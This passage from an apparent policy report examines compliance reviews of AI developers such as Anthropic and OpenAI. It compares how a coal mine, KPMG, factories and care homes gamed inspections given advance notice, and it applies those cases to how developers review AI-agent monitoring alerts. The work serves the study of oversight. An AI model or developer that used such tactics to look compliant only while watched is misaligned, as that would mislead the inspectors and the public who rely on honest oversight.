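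"Plausible" is well short of a finding that Anthropic broke its policy. The disagreement matters because developers attach many of their commitments to thresholds. If a company decides that its model is below a threshold, the commitments attached to that threshold don't yet apply, and a reviewer who accepts the decision has nothing to check. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex raised a similar problem. METR was able to examine Anthropic's decision using a private version of the Risk Report and other internal data.

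### The compliance reviews that companies promised

In 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 but retained the commitment to a roughly yearly review.

None of the reviews described above fulfils that commitment. METR's evaluators tested a monitoring system, measured the pace of research and assessed arguments about risk, but they did not check each of Anthropic's procedural commitments. It is unclear whether Anthropic or G42 has commissioned a review that does. One could have taken place in private, since a commitment to commission a review doesn't necessarily include publishing it. A yearly commitment made in 2025 would ordinarily have led to a first review by now, but without a published result, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept that commitment.

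McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how well it complies with its policy. The analysis could be informative, but a third-party review is supposed to test a company's account of itself.

### Embedded evaluators who have yet to report

Anthropic's next outside evaluation could come closer to a compliance review. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Most of the tasks planned in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) are technical, such as testing models and their safeguards. But Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can follow decisions as staff make them, speak directly to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. It adds that many details are still undecided.

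Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers (The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*), a standard Accenture would have trouble meeting.

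Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding but has disclosed other kinds of ties to AI companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with such staff.

Neither Anthropic's programme with Accenture nor OpenAI's four November agreements appear to have produced published findings yet. Apollo Research's final report on its four-month stay at OpenAI is unlikely to come out before March 2027.

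### What the companies knew in advance

In every completed review, the developer had agreed to take part.

| Review | What it examined | What the developer knew or controlled beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | Strength of a safeguard | It had agreed to host an evaluator |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Cause of an incident | It had agreed the questions, set the period and issued each invitation |
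| Frontier Risk Report | Risk from internal AI agents | All four companies had agreed to take part |
| METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic | Pace of research, and the company's view of the risk | It had begun arranging the work earlier in the year |
| Jurkovic and colleagues | Arguments in a Risk Report | It had written the document under review |

The first visit to OpenAI came only hours after the two sides approved the questions. That is very short notice by the standards of other industries, but the team still didn't get complete data. The incident had ended more than two weeks earlier, and OpenAI selected the first transcripts. There is no sign that it did so to mislead. It was still working out what had happened, and it later supplied most of what the team asked for. The team discovered how much was missing by comparing the transcripts with a second source.

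Outsiders who test a model before release often get little notice themselves. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often hear only 10 to 14 days before the public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model instead of the agreed five, so it reduced the scope of its tests.

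None of these reviews can show how advance notice affects what a developer lets outsiders see. Measuring that would require comparing announced and unannounced visits at similar sites, and no AI developer is known to have received an unannounced visit.

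## How have organisations used advance notice of inspections?

An organisation that learns of an inspection in advance can fix problems permanently, improve things only for the visit, steer the inspectors towards its best work, or falsify evidence. Official findings describe in detail how staff at a coal mine and an accounting firm in the United States misused advance notice. Those at the mine had only minutes of warning, while those at the accounting firm had weeks and knew which files the inspectors would open.

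### Four responses to notice

Suppose air leaks through a damaged wall in a coal mine, so too little reaches one group of miners. The managers then learn that an inspector is coming.

| Response | What the managers do | What the inspector finds | What the miners have a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting repair | Rebuild the wall | Enough air | Enough air |
| Temporary improvement | Divert air from another part of the mine | Enough air | Too little air |
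| Selective display | Stop work there and show the inspector a better section | Enough air in the better section | Too little air |
| Falsification | Write a false air reading in the record book | A good reading on paper | Too little air |

Only the lasting repair serves the purpose of the inspection without misleading the inspector. It is a good result even if the managers made it only because an inspector was coming, as long as they leave the old records unchanged. An inspector checking whether the mine met its duties last month needs those records to see that the air was bad then.

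An inspector's air meter gives the same reading after a temporary improvement as after a lasting repair. The inspector can tell them apart only by getting readings from ordinary days or by returning without warning.

A temporary improvement needn't involve lying, and the managers may even intend to keep it up. Selective display can also be entirely factual, since the better section does have enough air. Both are therefore harder to punish than a false entry in a record book, although they may give the inspector the same wrong impression.

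### Minutes of warning at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners and injured two at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia coal mine run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal regulator, concluded that methane had caught fire and set off a much larger explosion of coal dust. MSHA's investigation report, *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion* (Page, Watkins and colleagues), blames basic safety violations and calls the conditions "entirely preventable".

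MSHA's inspections were unannounced, and the law forbade anyone to warn the mine. But miners testified that staff on the surface routinely gave warnings. A former construction worker described calls going out once the inspectors reached a bridge near the mine. Security guards alerted the dispatchers, who told foremen underground by radio or mine phone. Several dispatchers testified that senior managers had ordered them to pass on the warnings and that there would be consequences if they didn't.

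The crews had only as long as it took the inspectors to reach them from the surface. One foreman said the rush was sometimes "chaos". Miners hung ventilation curtains more tightly, and managers redirected air to the section the inspector was heading for, which left less air for miners elsewhere. If a crew couldn't correct a hazard in time, the foreman shut the section down so the inspector couldn't see it in production. The crews therefore used both temporary improvement and selective display.

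Gary May, a superintendent at the Upper Big Branch mine, pleaded guilty to conspiring to impede the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). According to *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, he admitted giving warnings of inspections, often in code, and hiding poor airflow, piles of loose coal and shortages of rock dust. Rock dust is powdered stone that miners spread to stop coal dust from exploding. May also admitted ordering someone to falsify a mine examination book.

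Some of the deception did not depend on advance notice. The mine kept the legally required examination book and a second set of books for production and maintenance. Staff recorded some hazards only in the second set, which inspectors never saw. The company also underreported accidents. For 2009, it reported a rate of 5.81 for injuries that caused lost working days, but MSHA later audited the figures and found a rate of 10.24. The national rate for similar mines was 4.04.

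Managers also kept miners from talking. One miner testified that his boss had told him not to speak to inspectors, and others feared losing their jobs if they complained. MSHA had an anonymous hotline but received no complaint about underground conditions at the mine for about four years before the explosion.

The inspectors still found many violations. In the five quarters before April 2010, they spent 2,070 hours on regular inspections at the mine and wrote more than 500 citations. In the 2009 fiscal year, MSHA issued the mine more orders for "unwarrantable failure", a category for especially negligent violations, than it issued to any other coal mine in the country. It also made 40 spot inspections between January 2009 and the explosion.

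The mine still had violations on its record, but the warnings kept inspectors from seeing how it normally ran. After the explosion, investigators collected 1,353 dust samples from the affected area. They found that 90.5% failed to meet the legal standard, which they took as an indication of conditions before the explosion.

Nobody can know whether inspections without warning would have prevented the deaths. Page and colleagues identify Massey's unlawful policies and practices as the root cause, and say the warnings limited what inspections could achieve. An inspector who had seen an ordinary shift might have closed a dangerous section, but the mine's operator had often failed to correct hazards that its own examiners recorded.

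### How the warnings came to light

The full system of warnings became public only after the explosion, when investigators interviewed 269 people and reviewed about 88,000 pages of documents. Hughie Stover, the head of security, had instructed the guards to give the warnings, according to *Former Mine Security Chief Sentenced to Three Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2012). He told investigators that he would have fired any guard who gave one. He also had someone throw away thousands of pages of security documents. A jury convicted him of making false statements and obstructing the investigation.

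May received 21 months in prison. David Hughart, who had run a different Massey division, received 42 months, according to KCUR's *Former Massey Exec Gets 42 Months In Mine Disaster Case* (2013). Mining Monthly reported that Hughart admitted working with others to warn miners of inspections at his own company and other Massey mines between 2000 and March 2010.

Don Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive, received a year in prison and a $250,000 fine for conspiring to violate safety standards. Business Insurance (2016) notes that the offence was a misdemeanour and that the jury acquitted him of all the felony charges. His conviction is therefore weaker evidence about the warnings than the admissions by May and Hughart.

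The visits were already unannounced, but the mine exploited the time between an inspector's arrival on the property and arrival at the coal face. To prevent that, inspectors have to control communications as well as keep the date secret.

### The American ban on warning mines

Before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, people often telephoned mines to say that inspectors were on their way, according to *What qualifies as 'advance notice' under the Mine Act?* (Doran and Lopez, 2022), written by two lawyers at a firm that specialises in employment and safety law. Section 103(a) of the Act prohibits giving anyone advance notice of an inspection.

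Anyone who warns of an inspection faces a fine of up to $1,000, imprisonment or both. MSHA can also fine the mine operator, and the government can ask a court for an injunction (Stricklin and Merrifield, 2010, *Prohibition of Advance Notice of § 103(a) Inspections*). The ban has a few exceptions. For example, if a miner reports an imminent danger, MSHA must notify the operator, who can then guess that an inspector will follow.

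A $1,000 fine is small compared with the cost of stopping production in a coal mine. Prosecutors charged Stover, May and Hughart with more serious offences, such as conspiracy and lying to investigators.

MSHA enforces the ban with a method it calls "capture the phones". One inspector stays on the surface and listens to the mine's phone lines while the rest of the team travels underground. In one case, an inspector heard someone underground ask, "Do we have any company outside?" The dispatcher replied that he thought so. MSHA treated this as a coded warning and issued a citation. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the citation violated the right to free speech.

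The ban on advance notice is harder to apply once an inspection has started. Doran and Lopez describe a supervisor who, on the second day of a three-day inspection, worked out that the inspector would reach the storage yard by evening. He sent a crew to check whether the yard needed cleaning. The inspector found them there, learned why they had come and issued a citation for advance notice.

Doran and Lopez question this, since the supervisor hadn't told anyone that inspectors were on the property. They advise operators to continue normal cleaning and repairs during an inspection but to avoid presenting the work as being about MSHA. This may be sound legal advice, but it does little to improve the evidence, because the inspector would find the same clean yard whatever reason the supervisor gave.

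### KPMG and the list of audits

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspects the Big Four accounting firm KPMG every year. It confidentially selects some of the firm's audits and then tells the firm which ones it will examine. KPMG therefore always knew that inspectors were coming, but its staff wanted the list of audits early enough to act on it.

KPMG had a strong motive to find out which of its audits would be inspected. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, and he brought confidential documents with him. They included the list of audits to be inspected that year and the criteria for choosing them, according to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates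 American financial markets. KPMG admitted the facts in the order.

KPMG got the 2015 list after it had locked all but two of the files against ordinary editing, and its staff do not appear to have changed any of them. But the list still helped them prepare for interviews, which locking the files could not prevent. Sweet explained to some of the partners in charge of these audits why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, which helped them tailor their answers to the inspectors. KPMG's training materials stressed the importance of giving the "best first answer".

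The next leak came early enough for KPMG to edit the audit files. On 28 March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion, telephoned a former colleague who now worked at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its reports on these clients' accounts, but professional standards allowed up to 45 days after a report to assemble the final file. Auditors still had to finish the audit work itself before issuing the report.

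Seven of the 13 clients were banks in an internal KPMG programme that checked how auditors tested the banks' allowances for bad loans. Over the next few weeks, senior staff reviewed the seven files and suggested changes, and the audit teams decided which to make. To hide the reason for the reviews, a partner told the teams for all 35 banks in the programme that the work was a routine part of wrapping up the programme.

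Knowing which files will be inspected can matter more than knowing the date of the inspection. Because KPMG had the list, its staff could concentrate on seven of the 35 files in the programme. If they had known only the date, they would have had to improve all 35 to be sure of covering those seven.

The SEC's order does not describe each edit, so it is unclear how many only clarified real work and how many hid the fact that work had not been done. Hiding missing work would be falsification, but even edits that only clarified real work would mislead inspectors who took these files as typical of KPMG's work.

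### What the replacement sample revealed

In its 2016 inspection, the PCAOB did not criticise how KPMG had audited the banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where it had regularly found problems. It considered two of the audits it reviewed so successful that it wanted to learn why. Thomas Whittle, the partner responsible for PCAOB inspections, worried that KPMG would struggle to explain a return to poor results if it couldn't get the list of audits to be inspected again.

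After learning of the leak, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks as replacements. It found deficiencies in the auditing of loan allowances at six of them.

If each of the seven banks on the leaked list had also had a 60% chance of such a deficiency, the probability of finding none would have been 0.4^7, or about 1 in 600. This comparison is rough because ten banks are a small sample, the two groups may have differed, and inspectors who knew about the leak may have looked harder. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the edits made a real difference to the result.

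In early 2017 Wada leaked another list, of 47 clients. When Sweet asked what to do with it, David Middendorf, one of KPMG's most senior audit partners, replied that the information was "too good not to use". The audits on this list were still in progress, so KPMG had much more scope to improve them. But one partner whom Sweet warned about her audit suspected that the firm had obtained confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB before anyone changed the relevant files.

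In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. The settlement also covered staff who had cheated on training exams, so the sum doesn't measure how seriously the SEC took the leaks alone (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). In 2021 the SEC barred Whittle from practising before it as an accountant (SEC, *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA*, 2021).

Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that all six convictions in the criminal case were eventually thrown out over the definition of "property", after an appeals court held in another case that a regulator's confidential information is not property under the wire fraud law. This decided which crime the conduct could amount to, and does not cast doubt on the facts KPMG admitted.

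An unannounced visit would probably not have prevented the edits, because the list of audits to be inspected existed weeks in advance and a PCAOB employee leaked it. Locking the files sooner would have helped, and KPMG now locks them within two business days of issuing a report. Inspectors could also choose at least part of the sample after they arrive, so that part could not be leaked in advance, but they would have less time to study the chosen audits before the visit.

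### Second payrolls and coached workers in factories

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to check pay, working hours and safety at their suppliers' factories. Some factories are known to deceive auditors by keeping a duplicate set of time and wage records to show them, or by coaching workers on what to say. The Upper Big Branch mine similarly kept a second set of books and told workers not to talk to inspectors.

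Suppose a factory's employees work 70 hours a week, but a clerk keeps a second payroll that lists 48. The clerk has to update it every month, whether or not a visit is due, so an auditor who arrives unannounced will get the same false payroll as one who gave a month's notice. If the factory had no second payroll, a month might be long enough to invent one.

Surprise inspections probably work better against coaching, since a manager with a month's notice can coach particular workers on particular questions. But a manager can give workers a standing order to say "48 hours" without any notice of an inspection, and those who fear for their jobs may follow it.

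As with the alert tickets and login records, an auditor is most likely to catch the false payroll by comparing it with a record that staff keep for another purpose. A quality-control log might list shirts that staff checked on a Sunday when the time cards show the factory closed. Private interviews away from the factory may also help.

It is difficult to measure how often factories do this, because an auditor who accepts a convincing duplicate records the factory as compliant. Counting only the duplicates that auditors catch leaves out the most successful ones.

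### How common is this?

Upper Big Branch and KPMG are well documented because one ended in 29 deaths and the other in a large penalty. A company that hears of an inspection, fixes a faulty alarm and keeps it working is unlikely to attract an official investigation. A collection of cases like these will therefore greatly overstate how often companies respond to notice with misconduct rather than lasting repairs.

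The available counts don't show how common such warnings are. After the explosion, MSHA inspected 57 coal mines and found that operators at two of them (3.5%) had warned miners underground. MSHA had picked these mines for their poor records, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary mines. The true share among the 57 may also be higher, because MSHA could count only the warnings it detected. In 2012 MSHA published details of further warnings. ISHN's *Illegal and advance notice of mine inspections still going on* (2012) treated these as a sign that the problem persisted, but a list of incidents doesn't give a rate.

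Recorded violations can also fall while illegal warnings of inspections continue. Doran and Lopez credit early enforcement with a steady decline in advance-notice violations through the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Yet Hughart admitted to a decade of warnings at Massey mines, starting in 2000. Some of the decline may be real, but some may only reflect operators being caught less often.

The two cases are better evidence of what is possible. A few minutes' notice was enough to change the airflow an inspector measured at Upper Big Branch, and a few weeks' notice was enough for KPMG to revise seven bank audits. Both schemes involved many people and still lasted for years. KPMG's ended when a partner became suspicious and others passed on her concerns, while the miners at Upper Big Branch were too afraid to report the advance warnings.

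## What do comparisons of announced and unannounced inspections show?

Upper Big Branch and KPMG are extreme cases, so they are weak evidence of how much difference notice usually makes. Researchers have tried to measure this, mostly in health care. Some studies measure detection, meaning whether inspectors find more problems when they arrive without warning. Others measure behaviour, meaning whether staff work differently when they expect an inspection or have inspectors in the building. The best trial of detection found no clear difference between announced and unannounced inspections, while the studies of behaviour found that staff worked differently even though the inspections were officially unannounced.

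### A randomised trial in Danish hospitals

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) provides the strongest evidence on detection. The study randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. The inspections took place between August 2014 and March 2015.

The organisers gave all 23 hospitals a date for a meeting between inspectors and managers, and let them believe that the inspection would fill the two days before it. Inspectors visited the announced group on those days but arrived at the other hospitals about three months early. Each team was a doctor and a nurse, drawn at random from nine trained inspectors. The teams checked hospital departments against 113 indicators from the national accreditation standards, which covered organisation, patients' progress through care, and safety.

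The inspectors made 16,202 judgements. The researchers treated an indicator as met only if the department implemented it consistently, so even "a few deviations" counted as a problem.

| | Unannounced | Announced | Extra problems found without notice, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All indicators not consistently met | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.60 (−1.31 to 2.51) |
| Six critical safety standards not consistently met | 2.6% | 1.9% | 0.78 (−2.44 to 4.01) |

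The differences in the last column come from a statistical model, so they don't exactly match what simple subtraction would give. Neither difference is statistically significant. Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced inspections were no more effective than announced ones at detecting problems, and Denmark kept its announced inspections.

### What the Danish trial could have missed

The trial found no difference but did not rule one out. The upper end of the first interval is 2.51 percentage points. Compared with the 3.5% that inspectors found with notice, an increase of that size would mean roughly 70% more problems. The trial was designed to detect a larger effect, a rise from 5% of indicators to 10%.

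The 16,202 judgements also contain less information than the same number of independent judgements would, because judgements from the same hospital tend to be alike. The usual rule of thumb divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of judgements per hospital and *ρ* is the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if judgements from one hospital are no more alike than judgements from different hospitals, and 1 if they are identical. The hospitals supplied 704 judgements each on average. The researchers had assumed a *ρ* of 0.01, which would make the total equivalent to about 2,000 independent judgements. They then measured 0.11, which makes it equivalent to only about 200.

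Ehlers and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole hospitals, which should allow for this problem. However, only 78 of the 100 calculations for the main result worked. By the rule of thumb, the first interval should be more than twice as wide as the published one. If so, the trial couldn't rule out even a doubling of the problems found.

Seven of the 30 hospitals invited declined to take part, which is probably a minor weakness. The researchers saw no reason to expect these hospitals to differ in quality from those that took part, and think they declined because their next full inspection was due right after the trial.

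The low stakes matter more, because managers who expected a visit had no formal reason to prepare for it. The hospitals knew that the results would stay private and wouldn't affect their accreditation. If managers didn't prepare, inspectors in both groups saw hospitals in their ordinary state. There were rumours that some managers had deliberately chosen not to prepare, but the researchers couldn't confirm them.

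The hospitals also had few failings to hide. They met about 96% of the indicators, and all of them fully met two further safety standards, including the one on treating cardiac arrest. Outright failures, the worst grade, made up 1.35% of judgements in the unannounced group and 0.94% in the announced group. This might mean surprise helps inspectors find the most serious problems, but the researchers did not test the difference, and one or two weak hospitals could account for it.

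The unannounced group was also somewhat prepared, because it was expecting inspectors three months later. Danish hospitals had never had an unannounced inspection before, so the trial can't show whether regular surprise visits would lead them to keep higher standards all year.

### Smaller studies with mixed results

*Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) found only three relevant earlier articles. It also reports an exploratory study in which inspectors visited Dutch nursing homes without notice and later returned with notice. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave better insight into the quality of care. Klerks and colleagues considered announced visits the best way to assess how a home is organised and whether it has the preconditions for good care.

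The fixed order of the visits makes the result harder to interpret. The homes had time to correct faults before the second, announced visit, which should have made the unannounced visits look better at finding risks. But any inspectors who knew the earlier results would have known where to look the second time, which would have helped the announced visits.

*Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017) describes an Australian trial in which 20 health care organisations and seven general practices received two days' notice of an inspection. The usual notice was four months for the hospital programme and a year for the general practices. Overall ratings were similar to those from each organisation's last ordinary inspection, but more organisations fell below the pass mark, largely because they did worse on clinical standards. Scores on organisational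 standards, such as how a hospital handles complaints, hardly differed.

This trial was much weaker than the Danish one because nobody assigned the notice period at random, the sample was small, and the organisations may have changed since their previous inspection. Still, the Australian and Dutch results are fairly consistent. A complaints procedure is much the same from day to day, whereas the care a patient receives depends on who is working and how busy they are.

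Hinchcliff and colleagues also describe a 1996 study by Fiene of American childcare centres. Inspectors visited a random sample of centres without notice and compared the results with those of an announced inspection from the previous six months. Good centres did equally well both times, but poor ones did worse when they had no warning.

The drop among poor centres is more convincing because chance alone would tend to raise their scores. A centre that scores badly once has often had some bad luck, so its next score should on average be a little better. The drop suggests that advance notice helps most where there is most to hide. An average across mainly good organisations, such as the Danish hospitals, could easily conceal this.

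### How effort changes between inspections

Behaviour between inspections is hard to measure because inspectors normally see an organisation only while inspecting it. American nursing homes are an exception, since they must submit payroll records of how many hours their care staff work each day. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) used these records for 2017 to 2019 to track homes' staffing from one inspection to the next.

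The inspections are unannounced but fairly easy to predict. The law requires one at least every 15 months and about one a year on average, and 74% come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last. The probability of an inspection in a given week if none has happened yet in the cycle (the hazard rate) stays close to zero until about week 35 and then climbs steeply.

They combined several measures into a single index of effort. Most measure staffing, such as total hours, registered nurses' hours and weekend hours per resident. Two measure the share of residents whom staff do not physically restrain and the share who do not receive antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to sedate people. They used factor analysis, which assumes that all these measures partly reflect one hidden quantity and gives more weight to those that tend to rise and fall together.

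The researchers then estimated how average effort in each week since the last inspection differed from week 30. They allowed for lasting differences between homes and for events that affected every home in the same calendar week, such as holidays.

Effort jumps during the inspection, then declines for about 20 weeks, the period in which inspectors may return to check on corrections. It stays low in the middle of the cycle and rises again as the next inspection becomes likely. Homes in states with shorter cycles increase their effort sooner, which is good evidence that they are responding to the risk of inspection. For-profit homes respond more than non-profit ones.

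Patients' survival over the following four weeks shows the same pattern, with mortality 5.4% lower when effort is one standard deviation higher. To check whether homes were admitting healthier patients at certain times, the researchers predicted each patient's survival from information recorded before admission. The predictions didn't change detectably over the cycle, but the researchers can't exclude differences that the medical records missed.

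### Why it pays to wait

Gandhi and colleagues modeled how a home would behave under other inspection timetables. In the model, the home chooses each week how much effort to make. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and sudden changes are especially expensive because the home has to find staff quickly or pay overtime.

If inspectors come, the result depends on the home's accumulated effort, *s*:

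*s* this week = 0.75 × effort this week + 0.25 × *s* last week

The researchers estimated these weights from inspection results. Under these estimates, about 94% of accumulated effort comes from the latest two weeks. A home that worked hard in the spring and slackened in the summer would get almost no credit for its spring work in an autumn inspection.

The home chooses its effort to get the best total of three things:

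−(cost of effort) + *h* × (inspection result + value of starting a new cycle) + (1 − *h*) × (value of reaching next week uninspected)

Here *h* is the hazard rate for that week, and the model slightly discounts future values. When *h* is close to zero, extra effort brings almost no reward, so the home saves its money. As *h* rises, effort becomes worthwhile, and the home builds it up early to avoid a sudden, expensive increase.

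Concentrating the risk of inspection in a few weeks produces less effort overall than spreading it evenly, because each increase in risk adds less effort than the last. As an illustration, suppose effort equals the square root of the weekly risk in per cent. If the risk is zero in half the weeks and 4% in the others, average effort is (0 + 2)/2, or 1. If it is 2% every week, average effort is √2, or about 1.4, with roughly the same number of inspections.

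### What unpredictable timing is worth

The researchers used the model to compare inspection timetables. They measured how much the regulator knew by the share of variation in quality explained by a home's long-run record and latest inspection.

| Timetable | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information in an average week |
|---|---|---|
| Current number and timing | 886 | 56.3% |
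| Same number, equally likely every week | 978 | 54.8% |
| Same number, in a fixed week that the home knows | 771 | 56.3% |
| 25% more inspections, current timing | 1,112 | 58.9% |

Making the timing unpredictable would save about 92 more lives a year without adding inspections. This 10% gain is about what the model predicts from 10% more inspections. Inspecting in a fixed and known week would save about 115 fewer lives than the current timing. This last comparison is the study's closest to announced inspections, but it is simulated because no home in the data had a fixed inspection date.

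Some summaries put the benefit of unpredictability at 12% instead of 10%. The higher figure comes from an earlier version of the same research, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), which estimated the gain at 12.2%. The May 2026 revision lowered it to 10%, which is the figure to use. The earlier estimate amounts to about 104 extra lives a year, which is outside the revised paper's 95% interval of 88 to 96. Changes to the data or model can evidently move the estimate further than that interval suggests.

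Unpredictable timing would leave some homes waiting much longer for an inspection. With an average of one inspection every 53 weeks and the same chance each week, the probability of going more than 65 weeks (about 15 months) without one is (52/53)^65, or 29%, and the probability of going two years is about 14%. This schedule would therefore break the 15-month legal limit quite often, and the regulator would be working from older information. Gandhi and colleagues judge this drawback to be small. A regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current timing.

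Many other inspections are predictable too. Gandhi and colleagues plotted the chance of a visit against the time since the last one for mines, New York restaurants, public housing and several kinds of factory, including drug plants. In each case, the time since the last inspection was a good guide to whether another was near. The plots cover only the timing of visits, not whether restaurants clean less or drug plants test less carefully when an inspection is unlikely.

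### What happens once inspectors arrive

Staff can change what they do once inspectors arrive, even if they had no warning. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender (2025) studied daily changes at American nursing homes around inspections. On the busiest day, nurses at an average home worked a total of 10.2 more hours than usual, and nurse assistants 6.6 more. Admissions fell by 9%, and temporary discharges, in which patients left and returned within two weeks, rose by 4%. Both changes leave fewer residents per staff member.

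Nearly all of this stopped as soon as the inspection ended. Staff hours returned to their usual level the next day, or dropped slightly below it. Vaccination rates took about two weeks to fall back, because residents stay vaccinated and the rate falls only as new residents replace them.

Homes may have innocent reasons for some of the extra staffing. Gandhi and colleagues note that the jump in staffing starts on the day inspectors arrive, and suggest that homes call people in to help the inspectors with tours and interviews. Inspectors would still see a better-staffed home than residents usually have. Chen and Dillender couldn't establish whether some homes began preparing before the inspectors arrived, because the records of start dates are unreliable.

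The best-known study of hospitals found a slightly lower death rate among patients admitted during unannounced inspections. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 American hospitals during inspection weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the 244,787 patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the nearly 1.5 million admitted in the other weeks, a difference of about one death for every 550 patients. The study included no announced inspections. Hinchcliff and colleagues call it well designed, but say it remains unclear whether surprise mattered or whether any inspection would have had the same effect.

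Patients benefited while these inspections were under way, but the inspections are poor evidence of what an ordinary week looks like, even when they are unannounced.

Inflated inspection results can still be useful for ranking facilities. Chen and Dillender found that patients who went to a nursing home with an above-average inspection rating were 0.8 percentage points less likely to die within 90 days. They compared patients who lived nearer to a highly rated home with those who lived nearer to a poorly rated one, so that sicker people's choice of home wouldn't distort the result. The ratings predicted mortality better among homes that added fewer staff for inspections.

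### Why inspectors may miss a change in effort

The Danish trial and the American nursing-home studies don't contradict each other, because they compare different things. In the Danish trial, one group knew the inspection date and the other was inspected three months before it expected to be. The nursing-home studies compared weeks when an inspection was likely with weeks when it wasn't. A home can let its standards slip for half the year and still get the same results from announced and unannounced inspections if both happen when it is expecting one.

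A real change in effort may also cause only a small change in what inspectors record. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the rise in accumulated effort over a cycle reduces the chance of a citation for a given fault by an average of 19.4%. If notice had the same effect in Danish hospitals, inspectors who found problems with 3.5% of indicators after giving notice would have found problems with about 4.3% (3.5/0.806) without it. The difference of 0.8 points is well inside the trial's interval and not far from the 0.6 points measured in the trial. This is only a rough check, because the 19.4% figure comes from American nursing homes, but it shows that the trial was too small to detect an effect of this size.

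The results also depend on which standards inspectors check. An inspector who checks whether a hospital has a procedure for identifying patients may find the same thing in any week, even if staffing falls by a tenth when no visit is due. If staff become careful as soon as an unannounced team arrives, the results of announced and unannounced inspections are even harder to tell apart.

### What carries over to AI developers

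The yearly audits that Illinois will require and the roughly yearly review that Anthropic has promised would happen about as often as nursing-home inspections. Suppose inspectors visit the invented developer every autumn. Staff might read each agent's full history from September onwards, when their managers start reminding them, but read only the summary in March. An inspector who arrived unannounced in October would see careful reviews and might report that staff always work this way.

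The developer's logs could reveal the change, as payroll records did for nursing homes. If a typical alert stayed open for 40 seconds in March and six minutes in October, something other than the alerts probably changed. The logs should ideally cover the whole year, because alerts from July to September would show only the end of the slack period.

Slackening probably affects some controls much more than others. A timer that pages a backup reviewer after 20 hours will keep doing so unless somebody switches it off, but how thoroughly a tired employee reads an alert at three in the morning depends on habit, workload and what the manager seems to want. The Dutch and Australian results suggest a similar division. Announced visits are probably good enough for checking that a rota, a written instruction or an incident procedure exists, but less reliable for judging daily work.

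The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI developers. The estimate that making inspections unpredictable is worth 10% more inspections depends on what nursing homes pay for staff and what they lose when inspectors cite them. At an AI developer, effort may depend more on the release schedule than on the inspection date. If a developer's reviewers are busiest just before a release, a predictable inspection in a quiet month would miss the weeks when compliance is worst, even if nobody prepared for it.

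AI developers would also have a stronger reason to prepare than participants in the Danish trial, where a bad result had no formal consequences. A developer that fails a compliance review may face a fine, bad publicity or pressure to delay a model. The childcare study suggests that the weakest organisations gain most from notice. If that holds for AI, a pass in an announced inspection is least reliable for the developers that are worst at following their own procedures.

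Ranking is less useful here than for nursing homes. Families choosing a home can still use ratings that are all somewhat too generous, as long as better homes rank higher. A compliance review, however, is meant to establish whether one company kept its promise. If the invented developer reviews every serious alert on time only while inspectors are present, it will wrongly pass, even if its rivals are worse.

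In their work on penalties, Chen and Dillender studied 14 kinds of citation and found that some led to lasting improvements, but those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect. Many commitments in AI safety frameworks are at least as vague, so a developer might not change much even after an inspector criticised it.

A trial like the Danish one would be almost impossible among AI developers, because twenty-three hospitals were too few to detect a moderate effect and only twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025. Comparing different weeks at the same developer, as the American researchers did with nursing homes, would be more practical. A year of alerts before and after an inspection could show whether reviews became quicker and less thorough once the inspectors had left, although one developer's results might not apply to others.

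## What could an AI developer change before a visit, and how can the visit be designed to limit it?

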